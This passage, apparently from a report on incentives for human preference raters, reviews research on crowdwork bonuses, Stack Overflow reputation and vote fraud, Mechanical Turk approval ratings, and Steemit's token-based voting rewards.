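An extra 1.3 typos is a modest gain on a list of 20. Workers found about 0.42 more typos for each additional minute they spent on the article, so the bonus had roughly the effect that would be expected from three more minutes of reading.

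In proofreading, giving everyone an extra dollar worked as well as giving it only to workers who met the target, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of an average of 97 cents. In the image task, the bonus worked better than the flat raise. Telling workers about an unconditional extra dollar before or after they accepted the task made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that they worked harder to repay a pleasant surprise.

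Ho and colleagues then varied the size of the bonus. A 5-cent bonus did not improve proofreading, but larger ones did, with diminishing returns. This fits the disappointing result for Shaw's 3-cent bonuses. It also helps explain why Yin and colleagues, with 100 workers in each group, found no difference in quality or effort between bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents on a base of 1 cent. Even the smallest of these bonuses was four times the base, and there was no group without one, so the experiment couldn't show whether a bonus was better than none.

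Yin and colleagues found that workers responded to changes in the bonus. Each person did two tasks in a row, and in one version they had to find five differences between two pictures. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 for the second task, the number of differences workers found dropped by 0.62 more than it did for workers offered 4 cents both times. A payer who starts with a generous bonus and later cuts it may get worse work than one who offers a small bonus throughout.

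Small quality bonuses are still in use. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching through text and images, paid its expert annotators $7 an hour with a quality adjustment of about 10%. Each annotator had around 50 questions at ten minutes apiece, so the adjustment was worth about $6 per person. As a share of pay, this is no bigger than the bonuses that failed, but people may notice $6 when they would ignore 5 cents. The proofreading experiments don't show whether the share or the amount matters, because the base pay was always 50 cents.

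The target for earning a bonus seems to matter less than the size of the bonus, within limits. Targets of 25% and 75% of the typos that others found gave similar improvements, although the evidence for 25% was weaker. A target of 100% gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers thought it was hopeless and gave up. The wording had a surprisingly large effect. Workers whose target was "25%" found 1.9 more typos than those told to find five, even though five was a quarter of the planted typos. The workers given the percentage didn't know how many typos there were, and may have aimed high to be safe.

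### The threat of rejection is already performance pay

In the proofreading experiment, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos if the researchers promised to pay them as long as they found at least one. Workers without the promise could earn the same 50 cents, so under the usual account of fixed pay they had no more reason to try. Ho and colleagues infer that these workers were trying partly to avoid rejection, and treated the fixed payment as if it depended on quality.

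Their model adds this belief to the standard principal-agent account. A worker chooses a level of quality $q$ to maximize

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

where $p$ is the base payment, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses, which may be quite wrong.

For example, suppose the base payment is 50 cents, and a worker thinks the requester will approve careless work 80% of the time and careful work 95% of the time. Being careful then adds 7.5 cents to the expected base payment. If the worker would want at least 30 cents for the extra effort, they won't make it. A $1 bonus that the worker expects to win 70% of the time with care and 30% without adds another 40 cents, for a total of 47.5 cents, so the worker makes the effort. A 5-cent bonus would add only 2 cents. Guaranteeing the base payment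 removes the 7.5-cent incentive, which is why a guarantee can make work worse.

In the model, a flat raise can also improve quality. If the base rises to $1.50, the same difference in approval chances is worth 22.5 cents, enough to persuade a worker who minds the effort a bit less. This may partly explain why higher prices did so little for quality on Google Answers, where refunds were so rare that answerers had little reason to worry about losing the fee.

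Mao and colleagues found separate evidence of this fear when they asked workers why they had stopped. Many said they weren't sure they were doing the job properly, and some of them didn't want to risk a rejection. So the threat of rejection can also drive away conscientious people, particularly on ambiguous items where they can't tell how they are doing. A preference rater in that position might skip the closest comparisons.

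*CrossNews-UA* (2025) paid workers 26 cents for each accepted judgment of how similar two news articles were. If a worker's answer failed a majority-vote check but came with comments that followed the instructions, the worker still received 15 cents. Raters with a minority view could therefore keep part of the payment, and they had a reason to write down how they had decided.

The effect of a promised bonus also depends on whether workers trust the requester to pay it. In the survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 73% said that a bonus would make them try harder, compared with 49% for higher ordinary pay. Some added that this held only if the requester had a good reputation, because nothing forced a requester to pay the bonus or to pay it on time. The workers were reporting on their own behavior and had an obvious interest in recommending bonuses, but their concern fits the model, in which even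 a large bonus has no effect if the worker doesn't expect to receive it.

### Which rating tasks respond to effort

Bonuses helped with proofreading and spotting differences but had little or no effect on transcription. Ho and colleagues argue that bonuses can improve work only on effort-responsive tasks, meaning tasks that a worker can do better with a reasonable amount of extra effort.

They suggest that before offering any bonus, the payer run a small pilot at a fixed price and plot the time each worker spent against the quality of the result. If slower workers did better, a bonus may be worthwhile. Slower workers did do better on both tasks that benefited from bonuses, but not on either transcription task. Workers already got 95% of the handwriting right without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75% of the accented speech right, but listening for longer didn't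 help, and they had probably reached the limit of their ability.

Four tasks is a small sample, and the plot shows only a correlation. Slower workers may be more conscientious, in which case making hasty workers slow down might not improve their work. A payer could get firmer evidence by randomly asking some raters to spend longer. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites later work by Ye and colleagues, who also found that money improved quality on effort-responsive tasks. It also cites a finding by Yin and Chen that money mostly affects moderately engaged workers, while the very engaged and the very disengaged hardly respond.

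Preference rating covers several kinds of work that would probably give different results on this test.

A decent bonus should improve how well raters check cited facts. Suppose an answer gives a date for a new law and links to a source. A rater who opens the link and reads the passage will catch errors that a rater who only looks at the link will miss, and the payer can verify the date too. The bonus might also draw raters' attention away from things the payer isn't checking, such as whether the answer is clear, which is the multitask problem again.

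When raters compare two mathematical proofs, another ten minutes may help someone who knows the field find a gap in the argument, but someone who doesn't will gain little from the extra time. The pilot should plot accuracy against time separately for the two groups. Experts may be both faster and more accurate than novices, so a combined plot could suggest that time makes no difference even if it helps every expert.

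When raters choose the nicer of two poems, the payer can't draw the plot, because there is no agreed measure of quality to put on it. Research on pay generally has the same limit. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out that the studies in which pay improved quality all relied on objective ways to check the work. Even the trial of bonuses on preference pairs in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) used only pairs for which a reward model's confidence in the answer was above 90%.

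A rater may well form a truer opinion of a poem by reading it twice, but a bonus can't reward that if the payer can't recognize the truer opinion. In the model, the chance of winning the bonus is then the same with or without care, so even a very large bonus gives no reason to read more closely. Paying for time at least removes the reward for rushing, although some of the time will be wasted. In the planet experiment, workers paid by the minute were inactive for 15% of their session, compared with about 10% in the other two groups.

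## Reputation scores: Stack Overflow points and crowdworker ratings

Unlike a performance bonus, which depends on one batch of work, a reputation score carries over from one batch to the next, so a careless hour can still hurt a contributor months later. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008, the score brings status and extra powers on the site but no money. On Mechanical Turk, a worker's score determined which jobs they could take.

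### How Stack Overflow awards points

Anyone can answer a question on Stack Overflow, and other users vote the answer up or down anonymously. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. Wang, German and colleagues (2021), in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, set out what each event is worth:

| Event | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Someone upvotes a user's answer | +10 |
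| Someone upvotes a user's question | +5 (+10 since November 2019) |
| The asker accepts a user's answer | +15 for the answerer, +2 for the asker |
| A user suggests an edit to a post and it goes through | +2, up to 1,000 in total |
| Someone downvotes a user's post | −2 |
| A user downvotes someone else's answer | −1 |
| Six people flag a post as spam or offensive | −100 |

A Stack Overflow user can earn at most 200 points a day from votes, although points from accepted answers and bounties don't count towards the cap. A bounty is a reward of 50 to 500 points that a user gives from their own score to attract answers to a question.

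Stack Overflow users unlock privileges as they earn points. In *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, Jiang (2024) counts 25 thresholds. The lowest, 10 points, lifts the restrictions on new users, and the highest, 25,000, gives access to the site's traffic statistics. Users need 15 points to upvote and 50 to comment on any post. With a few thousand, they can edit other people's posts without approval and vote to close questions. Twelve of the thresholds are at or below 200 points, so beginners gain a new privilege every few upvotes, while veterans may wait years for the next one.

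The site therefore also uses the score to choose who does much of the moderating. It chooses people whose posts other users have liked, which makes sense only if writing popular posts and judging other people's posts are similar skills.

### Badges and the rush before the threshold

Stack Overflow also gives badges for particular achievements, such as Civic Duty for voting 300 times. Voting is the site activity most like preference rating, so it would be useful to know whether a badge makes people vote more.

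In *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013), Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues model how badges change what people do on a site. In their model, each user has a favorite mix of activities and dislikes departing from it. Users get no value from a badge until they earn it, and they may lose interest in the site before then, so a badge motivates them little at first and more as they get closer to it. The model predicts that people will shift towards the rewarded activity as they approach the threshold and drift back afterwards. Stack Overflow's records seemed to fit this prediction, as average voting rose in the days before users earned a voting badge and fell soon after.

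Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* that a pattern like this can appear even if nobody cares about the badge. Suppose a user votes 5 times on most days but 40 times on one day in ten. Busy days account for 40 of every 85 votes, so the 300th vote has a 47% chance of falling on a busy day, even though only 10% of days are busy. If a researcher lines up many such users by the day they earned the badge and averages their activity, the average will peak around that day. Busy spells that last several days would spread the peak out, so it would look as if people had been speeding up.

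After allowing for this, Hoernle and colleagues found that at least 60% of highly active users who earned a badge showed no steering. Badges seem to influence a minority. But a badge for 300 votes works like a small piece rate, since it rewards the number of judgments whether or not the voter read the posts. A data vendor that gives raters a badge for their thousandth comparison should probably expect it to have little effect on most of them and to cause some rushed ratings among the rest.

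### What one anonymous upvote did

Stack Overflow users who receive more upvotes also write more answers, but they may just be keener or more skilled. Jiang isolated the effect of recognition by assigning upvotes at random.

Jiang first had to answer programming questions to earn voting rights on several accounts. Then, every day from August 31, 2023 to January 10, 2024, Jiang collected three-day-old answers that were still on the site and did not have a negative score. Jiang gave one anonymous upvote, worth 10 points, to half of the 12,182 people who had written them. Most participants were not regulars, and the median participant had written four answers and had 51 points.

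Within three weeks, 30.5% of the people who received the extra upvote had written another answer, compared with 26.1% of those who did not receive it. The gap was still about four percentage points after four months, so the upvote did more than bring forward answers that people would have written anyway. It raised the average number of new answers in the first three weeks from 1.03 to about 1.19. The upvote probably did not work as a reminder, because the site sends no email about upvotes and about 93% of people in both groups logged in during those weeks.

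The upvote had no clear effect on the quality of the answers, and there is no sign that it made people more careful. Among those who wrote again, both groups had about the same share of answers accepted by askers, average score, answer length and number of code examples. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because the upvote also changed who chose to write. The people it drew in had slightly worse records, though the difference could be due to chance.

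To explain why a single upvote matters, Jiang supposes that people value both the points themselves and the privileges that come with them. A user with $R$ points has utility

$$U(R) = \gamma R + \varphi\, q(R)$$

where $q(R)$ is the number of privileges unlocked, $\gamma$ is the value the user places on a point and $\varphi$ is the value of a privilege. Users don't know how many upvotes their next answer will get, so they estimate it from experience. After $n$ answers, one additional upvote raises the estimate by

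$$\frac{\theta}{n\theta+1}$$

where $\theta$ describes how uncertain the user was at the start. If $\theta$ is 1, an upvote makes someone with four past answers expect an extra 2 points from the next one, but someone with fifty expects only an extra 0.2.

The data only partly fit the prediction. People with more than ten past answers did respond little relative to their usual activity. But people with one or two answers, who were expected to respond most, responded less than those with five to ten (2.5 percentage points compared with 6.3).

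The thresholds make it possible to compare the value users place on points with the value they place on privileges. A user with 70 points who gets an upvote passes the threshold at 75 and is then further from the next one, at 100, than they were from the last. If they answer questions only for the privileges, they should slow down, while a user who moves from 87 points to 97 should speed up. The upvote actually increased answering in both groups, by 4.0 points among people it carried over a threshold and by 5.5 points among those it brought close to one. The difference was not statistically significant. Jiang's simulations suggest that only 26% as many people would contribute if they placed no value on the points themselves, compared with 84% as many if there were no privileges.

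Status probably matters more than privileges, then, but the simulated percentages are rough because the estimate of how much people value privileges has a standard error about half its size. The other motive, Jiang's $\gamma$, combines status with altruism and the pleasure of helping, and people learn from an anonymous upvote that their answer was useful to a stranger. Preference raters almost never get such feedback. A payer could cheaply tell raters when a reviewer used one of their explanations, though on this evidence it might keep them working longer without improving their judgment.

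### Cheating for points

A score that depends on other users' votes gives people a reason to collect votes dishonestly. In Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues' *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), the researchers searched the site's discussion boards for the phrase "voting ring" and read 1,697 of the 8,551 posts they found. They identified six kinds of fraud. Two of them, revenge downvoting and ganging up to close somebody's posts, lower another user's score. The later journal version, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues' *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (2025), counts four kinds in total. In the 2021 list, these four raise the cheat's own score:

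- In a voting ring, a group of friends, or one person with several accounts, upvote each other's posts. One moderator described students at a single university who created dozens of accounts, asked terrible questions, answered them with mostly plagiarized text and then voted for all of it.
- In bounty gaming, the asker gives the bounty to a friend instead of to the best answer. One user answered a question on the day the bounty appeared and heard nothing for five days. Hours before the deadline, a newcomer posted nearly the same answer with a few names changed, and the asker accepted it within minutes. A bounty also draws attention and votes to the question itself. With question upvotes now worth 10 points, six of them more than repay a 50-point bounty.
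- Badge hunters go after the Reversal badge, which rewards a very popular answer to a very unpopular question. A ring can produce both by voting the question down to −5 and the answer up to +20.
- Edit gaming means making trivial changes to other people's posts for 2 points each.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for the phrase "voting rings", so they were bound to find many, which weakens their conclusion that rings are the most common fraud.

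Their first detection algorithm looks for closed groups. It starts with pairs of users who have answered each other's questions, which gave 21,072 people, and links each asker to each answerer. It then divides the network into communities by looking for the division with the highest modularity,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the number of answers that users $i$ and $j$ have exchanged, $k_i$ is user $i$'s total number of exchanges, and $m$ is the total for the network. The last term is 1 if the two users are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The bracket measures how many more exchanges two users have had than expected by chance. Suppose two users have exchanged 13 answers with each other and none with anyone else, in a network with 50,000 exchanges. The number expected by chance is 13 × 13 / 100,000, or about 0.002,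 so the algorithm puts them in the same community.

The algorithm then keeps only communities that have no links to outsiders and at least one other suspicious feature, such as members always answering each other within 24 hours, accepting every answer they get from each other, or posting nearly identical questions.

The second algorithm ignores who deals with whom and flags people whose scores rose unusually fast between two quarterly snapshots of the site.

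Stack Overflow doesn't publish a list of cheats, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues checked whether the site had taken points away from the users they flagged. It had done so for 41% to 73% of the users flagged by the first algorithm, depending on the settings. The share was highest when the algorithm required at least eight exchanges, all within 24 hours, and lowest when it looked only for similar questions. Of the users flagged by the second algorithm, 61% to 87% had lost points.

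The second result is harder to trust, although it looks better. The average active user gained about 15 points a quarter, so the loosest setting, which required growth more than 28 times above the average, flagged anyone who gained more than about 435. A user with a few popular old answers could get the necessary 44 upvotes in three months without writing anything new. Stack Overflow also removes points when a voter's account disappears for innocent reasons, which is bound to happen occasionally to anyone with thousands of votes. The flagged users who had lost points had an average score of 19,190 and had lost an average of 147, less than 1%, so many of them may have been popular rather than dishonest. Those flagged by the first algorithm had lost 260 points out of about 5,500, which is closer to what one would expect from cheating.

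Stack Overflow's penalties were inconsistent. At least one member had lost points in 81% of the suspicious groups that the first algorithm found at its best setting, but every member had lost points in only 54%. One flagged user had lost points 78 times. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that many repeat offenders were still active.

The company has long kept its methods secret. In Stack Overflow's *more voting anomalies* (2009), it announced that it was deleting duplicate accounts used for voting and canceling votes that fell too far outside the normal pattern. It declined to explain how, so that users could not work around the checks. Secrecy probably makes cheating harder, but it also means that an honest user who loses points can't tell why. This is a nuisance on a hobby site and much more serious if the score decides whether someone can work.

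### Do points show who is an expert?

Even without fraud, a high score may reflect something other than skill. Wang and colleagues studied 93,053 Stack Overflow users with at least 1,000 points, using data from March 2017. Of these, 78.5% had earned most of their points from upvotes on their answers, but 13.8% had earned most of theirs by asking questions. One user had over 38,000 points, 89% of them from a single question. Stack Overflow has since doubled the reward for questions, so asking now counts for more.

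Points from answers can also mislead. The median user got 12% of their points from a single answer and nothing from 35% of their answers. The most extreme answer in the study had 27,928 upvotes, worth 279,280 points before the daily cap. Such an answer is presumably good, but its score mostly reflects how many people had the same problem. Early votes also tend to attract more votes, because voters can see the current scores of the answer and its author.

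Wang and colleagues suggest a different measure, the v-index, adapted from a common way of ranking scientists. A user has a v-index of 10 if they have written ten answers with at least ten upvotes each. One very popular answer can't raise it much. The study didn't test users' actual ability, so the evidence shows that points are a mixed measure, but not how badly they track skill or whether the v-index would track it better.

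On Google Answers, by contrast, reputation predicted the marks blind judges gave. One likely reason is that a Google Answers rating was an average, while Stack Overflow points are a running total. Someone who writes 1,000 mediocre answers will have a high total but a mediocre average. A total also doesn't fall over time, so a user who was an expert in 2012 and has since stopped learning keeps the score. A lifetime total is therefore a poor guide for a payer who wants to know whether a rater is careful today.

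Stack Overflow has lost most of its activity. Users asked 969 new questions in September 2026, compared with 207,169 in March 2014, the busiest month, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The monthly count had already fallen to 109,120 by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI is not the only cause. A University of Auckland researcher followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that high-reputation users left in disproportionate numbers, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). An executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) objected that people still use the site's knowledge but now reach it in other ways. Even if so, points alone evidently did not keep the people who had the most of them. A score that brings only recognition is presumably worth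 less when fewer people are there to see it.

### When the score decides who gets work

On Mechanical Turk, a worker's approval rate is the share of their submitted tasks that requesters have approved. Requesters who screened workers by this rate often set the cutoff at 95%.

In *Reputation as a Sufficient Condition for Data Quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2014) gave the same surveys to workers with approval rates above 95% and to workers with rates below 90%. The high-approval workers rarely failed questions designed to catch people who weren't reading, and they gave better data overall. In a second experiment, the best data came from workers who had both a high approval rate and a long record of completed tasks. The researchers concluded that requesters who select workers by reputation don't also need attention checks.

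The cutoff didn't stay reliable. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) compared several sources of survey participants in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* and found that Mechanical Turk's data were very poor even with a filter on approval ratings. The two studies were years apart and used different tests, so they don't show why the filter weakened. But the earlier study, like the Google Answers experiment, found only a correlation between good scores and good work. That correlation can disappear if requesters approve nearly everything or if careless workers learn to avoid rejection.

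Another flaw of approval rates is that a few rejections can disqualify a worker with a short record but barely affect one with a long record. If a newcomer with 96 approvals on 100 tasks gets two more rejections, perhaps from a single unreasonable requester, the rate falls to 94.1%, below the 95% cutoff. The worker then needs 18 approvals in a row to qualify again, all from requesters who don't apply the cutoff. A veteran with 10,000 tasks and a 99% rate could have the next 421 tasks rejected and still qualify.

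### Why nearly everyone ends up with a good rating

Requesters who rate workers usually bear few of the consequences. A worker who gets a bad rating may lose income and complain, while a good rating for poor work harms the next requester.

In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that the average public rating employers gave freelancers on a large online labor market rose over the years. Employers also gave private feedback that freelancers couldn't see, and it did not show the same rise, which suggests that better work doesn't fully explain the increase. After the platform began to publish averages of the private scores, these started to rise too.

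Rating inflation reinforces itself. Four stars is a compliment when most freelancers have three or four, but when the average is 4.8, it can lose someone their next job. So an employer who was fairly satisfied and doesn't want to hurt the freelancer gives five. This raises the average again, and the next employer learns a bit less from the score.

Making ratings private therefore seems to help only while they have no consequences, and ratings without consequences can't reward anyone. Reviewers who grade preference raters will probably feel the same pressure, particularly if a low grade means that someone they have worked with for months loses their job.

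Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2016) designed a system called Boomerang to give raters a stake in the accuracy of their ratings. A requester's ratings determined which workers saw that requester's next task first, so a sloppy worker who got top marks out of politeness would have early access to it. Workers also rated requesters, and tasks from requesters they had rated highly appeared at the top of their task lists. In field experiments, both sides gave ratings closer to their private opinions.

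Boomerang depends on requesters coming back, since the ratings given by someone who posts only one task won't affect their own future work. AI developers and data vendors usually return, so the idea should suit them. A vendor could send each reviewer more work from the raters that reviewer had scored highly, so reviewers who passed careless work would have to correct more of it later. The vendor would still need a second reviewer to check some of the work, because some reviewers might give their highest scores to raters whose work is quick to approve.

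### Workers rate the requesters

For years, Mechanical Turk officially scored workers but not requesters, and it gave workers no way to warn one another about unfair requesters.

Irani and Silberman's *Turkopticon* (2013) describes a browser extension of the same name that they built to show workers' reviews of a requester next to the requester's tasks. Workers scored requesters on how well they communicated, how generously and promptly they paid, and how fairly they approved work. Amazon did not run the extension, so requesters could not get a bad review removed by complaining to the platform.

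The reviews contained useful information. For *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov did tasks for requesters with good and bad Turkopticon scores. Requesters with good scores paid an effective hourly wage about 40% higher, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. In another experiment, the researchers posted tasks under different reputations, and a good reputation attracted workers faster with no loss of quality. So a payer that treats people well has a selfish reason to want honest reviews. Small requesters with good scores had the most to gain, since workers would not otherwise have known they were safe to work for.

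Turkopticon could warn workers about an unfair requester, but it couldn't reverse a rejection or repair an approval rate. The requester had usually already harmed the worker who wrote the warning.

### A score for preference raters

Preference raters' scores should measure only how well they judge, not how much work they have done. The simplest such score is the share of audited comparisons on which the rater agreed with careful reviewers. It should leave out comparisons on which the reviewers disagree, like the pair of summaries that split annotators 11 to 11. The vendor should also keep separate scores for different subjects, because someone can be good at checking code but bad at judging medical advice.

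The score also needs to account for difficulty. A rater who gets 70% right on comparisons where others average 65% is doing better than one who gets 85% right where others average 88%. Without this adjustment, raters will learn to skip hard items.

Old results should gradually lose weight. One simple rule updates the score after each audited comparison:

$$S_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{old}} + \lambda x$$

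where $x$ is 1 if the rater was right and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ sets the speed. The half-life is the number of audits after which an old result counts for half as much. Suppose a rater who is normally right 77% of the time, about the agreement rate on OpenAI's summarization project, starts flipping coins. After one half-life, their score will on average have dropped halfway to 50%, to 63.5%. Whether anyone can distinguish this from bad luck depends on the half-life:

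| Half-life, in audited comparisons | Typical random error in the score | Comparisons rated in one half-life, if the payer audits 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 points | 200 |
| 50 | 3.5 points | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2 points | 4,000 |

With a half-life of 10, an honest rater will quite often fall that low by chance. With 200, a low score is a clear signal, but the payer may have collected thousands of bad labels before it appears. About 50 seems a reasonable compromise. At two minutes per comparison, that is roughly a week of full-time work, and a rater who has a bad week can recover within the month. These rough figures treat every audit as independent, and a payer who audits more often can react sooner. A new rater's score means little until they have had a few dozen audits, so it shouldn't be a reason to dismiss them before then.

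Any rater should be able to contest a judgment that lowers their score. This matters more than it did on Stack Overflow, because a low score on an AI data platform can end someone's access to paid work. The rater would need to see the comparison and the reviewer's reason. Showing them reveals little that would help other raters, as long as the payer doesn't test anyone else on the same item. A second reviewer, who doesn't know what the first one decided, should then judge the comparison. If the rater was right, the vendor should restore the score and count the mistake against the first reviewer, who otherwise has no particular reason to be careful. To stop people from appealing everything, the vendor could limit each rater to a few failed appeals a month and leave successful ones unlimited.

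## Tokens and audience payouts: Steemit, X and Yupp

A voting ring on Stack Overflow can win only points and privileges. But on Steemit, a blogging site that opened in 2016, upvotes decided who received newly created cryptocurrency, which users could sell for ordinary money. The social network X pays creators according to how many of its subscribers see their posts. Yupp, a startup that closed in 2026, gave the public cashable credits for comparing AI answers, a task very close to preference rating.

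### How Steemit paid for upvotes

Steemit ran on the Steem blockchain, a shared public record of posts, votes and payments. The blockchain continually created new tokens, and according to a white paper by Steem (2017), 75% of each year's new tokens went to people who wrote posts and comments or voted on them. These tokens formed a reward pool, which the system divided among posts according to their votes. The total paid out each day didn't depend on the quality of the posts.

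On Steemit, a vote's strength depended on how many tokens the voter had locked up. If every account had one equal vote, someone could gain a thousand votes by opening a thousand accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. Weighting votes by tokens prevented this, because splitting the same tokens among more accounts added no voting power. Withdrawing locked tokens took 13 weeks, and Steem's designers hoped that people who couldn't sell quickly would vote for posts that made the site more valuable in the long run. Each vote also used up some of the holder's voting power, which recovered by 20 percentage points a day, enough for about ten full-strength votes.

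Until August 2019, a post's author received 75% of its payout and the people who had upvoted it, known as curators, shared the other 25%. Early curators got more. From June 2017, a curator's share depended on how much their vote had raised the square root of the post's vote total. Suppose 100 people with equal holdings vote for a post. The first voter gets √1/√100, or 10%, of the curators' money, and the last gets (√100 − √99)/√100, or about 0.5%. Bots could vote within seconds, so anyone who voted in the first 30 minutes gave up part of this reward.

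The bonus for early votes was supposed to pay people for finding good posts. But a curator could earn it without reading anything, by voting quickly for authors whose posts were always popular. Like other ways of paying for agreement, it rewarded people for predicting how others would vote.

### Squared votes and linear votes

If $R_i$ is the total voting strength behind post $i$, Steemit's payout rule was

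$$\text{payout}_i = \text{pool} \times \frac{w(R_i)}{\sum_j w(R_j)}$$

The function $w$ turns votes into a claim on the pool. Steemit started with the square of the votes, $w = R^2$, and later changed to a linear rule, $w = R$. With a pool of $100 and only two posts, the results are quite different:

| Rule | Post with 10 units of votes | Post with 1 unit of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | $99.01 | $0.99 |
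| Linear | $90.91 | $9.09 |

Under the squared rule, a post with ten times the support earned a hundred times the money. This gave large holders disproportionate power. If a post had no other votes, a vote from someone with 100 units gave it a weight of 10,000, compared with 1 for a vote from someone with 1 unit.

However, the squared rule made it harder to profit quietly from voting for oneself. Suppose the pool is $1,000, nine posts by other people have 10 units each, and a holder has 10 units to spend on their own writing:

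| Rule | All 10 units on one of the holder's posts | 1 unit on each of ten of the holder's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $100 | $100 |
| Squared | $100 | $10.99 |

Spreading $R$ units evenly over $k$ posts gives a total weight of $k(R/k) = R$ under the linear rule, so the holder loses nothing. Under the squared rule, it gives $k(R/k)^2 = R^2/k$, so spreading over ten posts cuts the total weight by nine tenths.

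This mattered because other users could see a post with a big payout and downvote it. Under the linear rule, a holder could spread self-votes over ten comments that nobody else would open. The squared rule made self-voting easier to spot, but it also rewarded self-voters for teaming up. Ten holders with 1 unit each have a combined weight of 10 if they all vote for their own posts, and 100 if they vote for one post and share the proceeds.

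### Self-voting and vote selling

Under the linear rule, a holder with 1% of the votes decides where $100 of a $10,000 daily pool goes. The holder earns about $25 of that, the curators' quarter, by voting for other people's posts, but can earn the full $100 by voting for their own, however bad those posts are.

Steem described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains by voting for themselves but the currency fails if everyone does it. It argued that large holders would behave because they had the most to lose if the token lost value. But most of the damage from a large holder's self-votes would fall on other people, which weakens the argument. If all the voting tokens are worth $50 million, this holder's are worth $500,000. Self-voting brings in an extra $75 a day, so the holder loses money only if those self-votes alone cut the token's price by more than 0.015% a day, or about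 5% a year.

Steem also relied on users to downvote abuse, comparing them to crabs in a bucket that pull down any crab trying to climb out. A downvote benefited everyone else, but the downvoter used up voting power that could have earned a reward and risked retaliation from the target. Steem wrote that eliminating abuse "is not possible and shouldn't be the goal".

A holder who didn't want to write posts could sell votes instead. Services known as bid bots took payments from authors and upvoted their posts in return. Suppose a bot's vote sends $10 to a post, of which the author gets $7.50 and the bot's owner $2.50. If the author pays $6 for the vote, the author profits by $1.50 and the owner collects $8.50, over three times the $2.50 an honest vote would have earned. Both gain, without anyone having to read the post, at the expense of everyone else who shares the pool.

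Steem changed its rules several times in response to problems like these:

| Date | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Linear rule replaced the squared rule | Give small holders more say |
| September 2018 | The period in which early voters gave up rewards fell from 30 minutes to 15, and the forfeited money went back to the pool instead of to the author | Remove an advantage for authors who voted for their own posts immediately |
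| August 2019 | Posts with few votes earned about half as much per vote as popular ones | Make scattered self-votes less profitable |
| August 2019 | Curators' share rose from 25% to 50% | Make honest voting pay better compared with self-voting and selling votes |
| August 2019 | Holders got a separate allowance of downvotes | Let people police abuse without losing income |

The 2019 changes brought back part of the squared rule's penalty for spreading votes thinly. They reduced the temptation to self-vote but didn't remove it. The holder in the example would now make $50 a day by voting for others, and could still make up to $100 by voting for themselves. Voting for others would pay as much as self-voting only if curators got the entire reward, which would leave authors no financial reason to write.

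### What happened to quality on Steemit

*A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) used a mathematical model to test whether Steemit's voting would bring the best posts to the top. In the model, each player likes each post to some degree between 0 and 1, and a post's true quality is the sum of these numbers across all players. The players take turns voting from a list sorted by votes so far, and have time to read only part of it.

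Kiayias and colleagues found that even if everyone voted honestly, the system might not put the best post first in a list of more than 70. Readers with limited time may never reach a good post near the bottom, so it doesn't get the votes it needs to rise. When some voters selfishly promoted particular posts, those posts rose substantially and the overall ranking got much worse. The study shows what selfish voters could do, in theory and in simulations, but doesn't measure how many real users did it.

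In *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, Li and Palanisamy (2019) analyzed 539 million operations by 1.12 million Steemit users between March 2016 and August 2018. They found that more than 16% of cryptocurrency transfers went to curators they suspected of being bots, and they identified a network of accounts supplying the bots. The 16% figure doesn't show what fraction of the reward pool went to bought votes, but it suggests that vote selling was a substantial business.

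Li and Palanisamy also concluded that control of the platform was much more concentrated than its design implied. Token holders elected the 21 validators who ran the blockchain, and a few large holders could sway the result. In early 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steemit and its large stock of tokens. Many users objected to the influence this gave Sun and moved to a copy of the blockchain called Hive. When voting power comes from tokens, people can buy it, and owning many tokens doesn't show that someone is a good judge of writing.

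The money didn't reliably go to useful posts either. *Can social news websites pay for content and curation?* (Thelwall, 2018) examined the first posts of 925,092 new members. These posts earned about one cent on average, though one earned $20,680. Friendly personal introductions earned more than informative posts. First posts may be a special case, since newcomers often introduce themselves, but Thelwall found that later posts also tended to earn more if they were personal.

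The Steem white paper predicts very uneven payouts and presents them as useful, because people will overestimate their chances, as they do in a lottery, and so do more work than their expected reward justifies. Uneven payouts are a poor fit for raters who depend on the income.

A developer could use a reward pool without Steemit's voting by having evaluators divide the money, as in Ought's dialog market. A fixed pool would keep the developer's costs predictable, but raters' income would be unpredictable because it would still depend on how many others took part. If 40 raters share $4,000 equally and another 40 join, each rater's pay falls from $100 to $50 for the same work.

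### Paying news writers by the click

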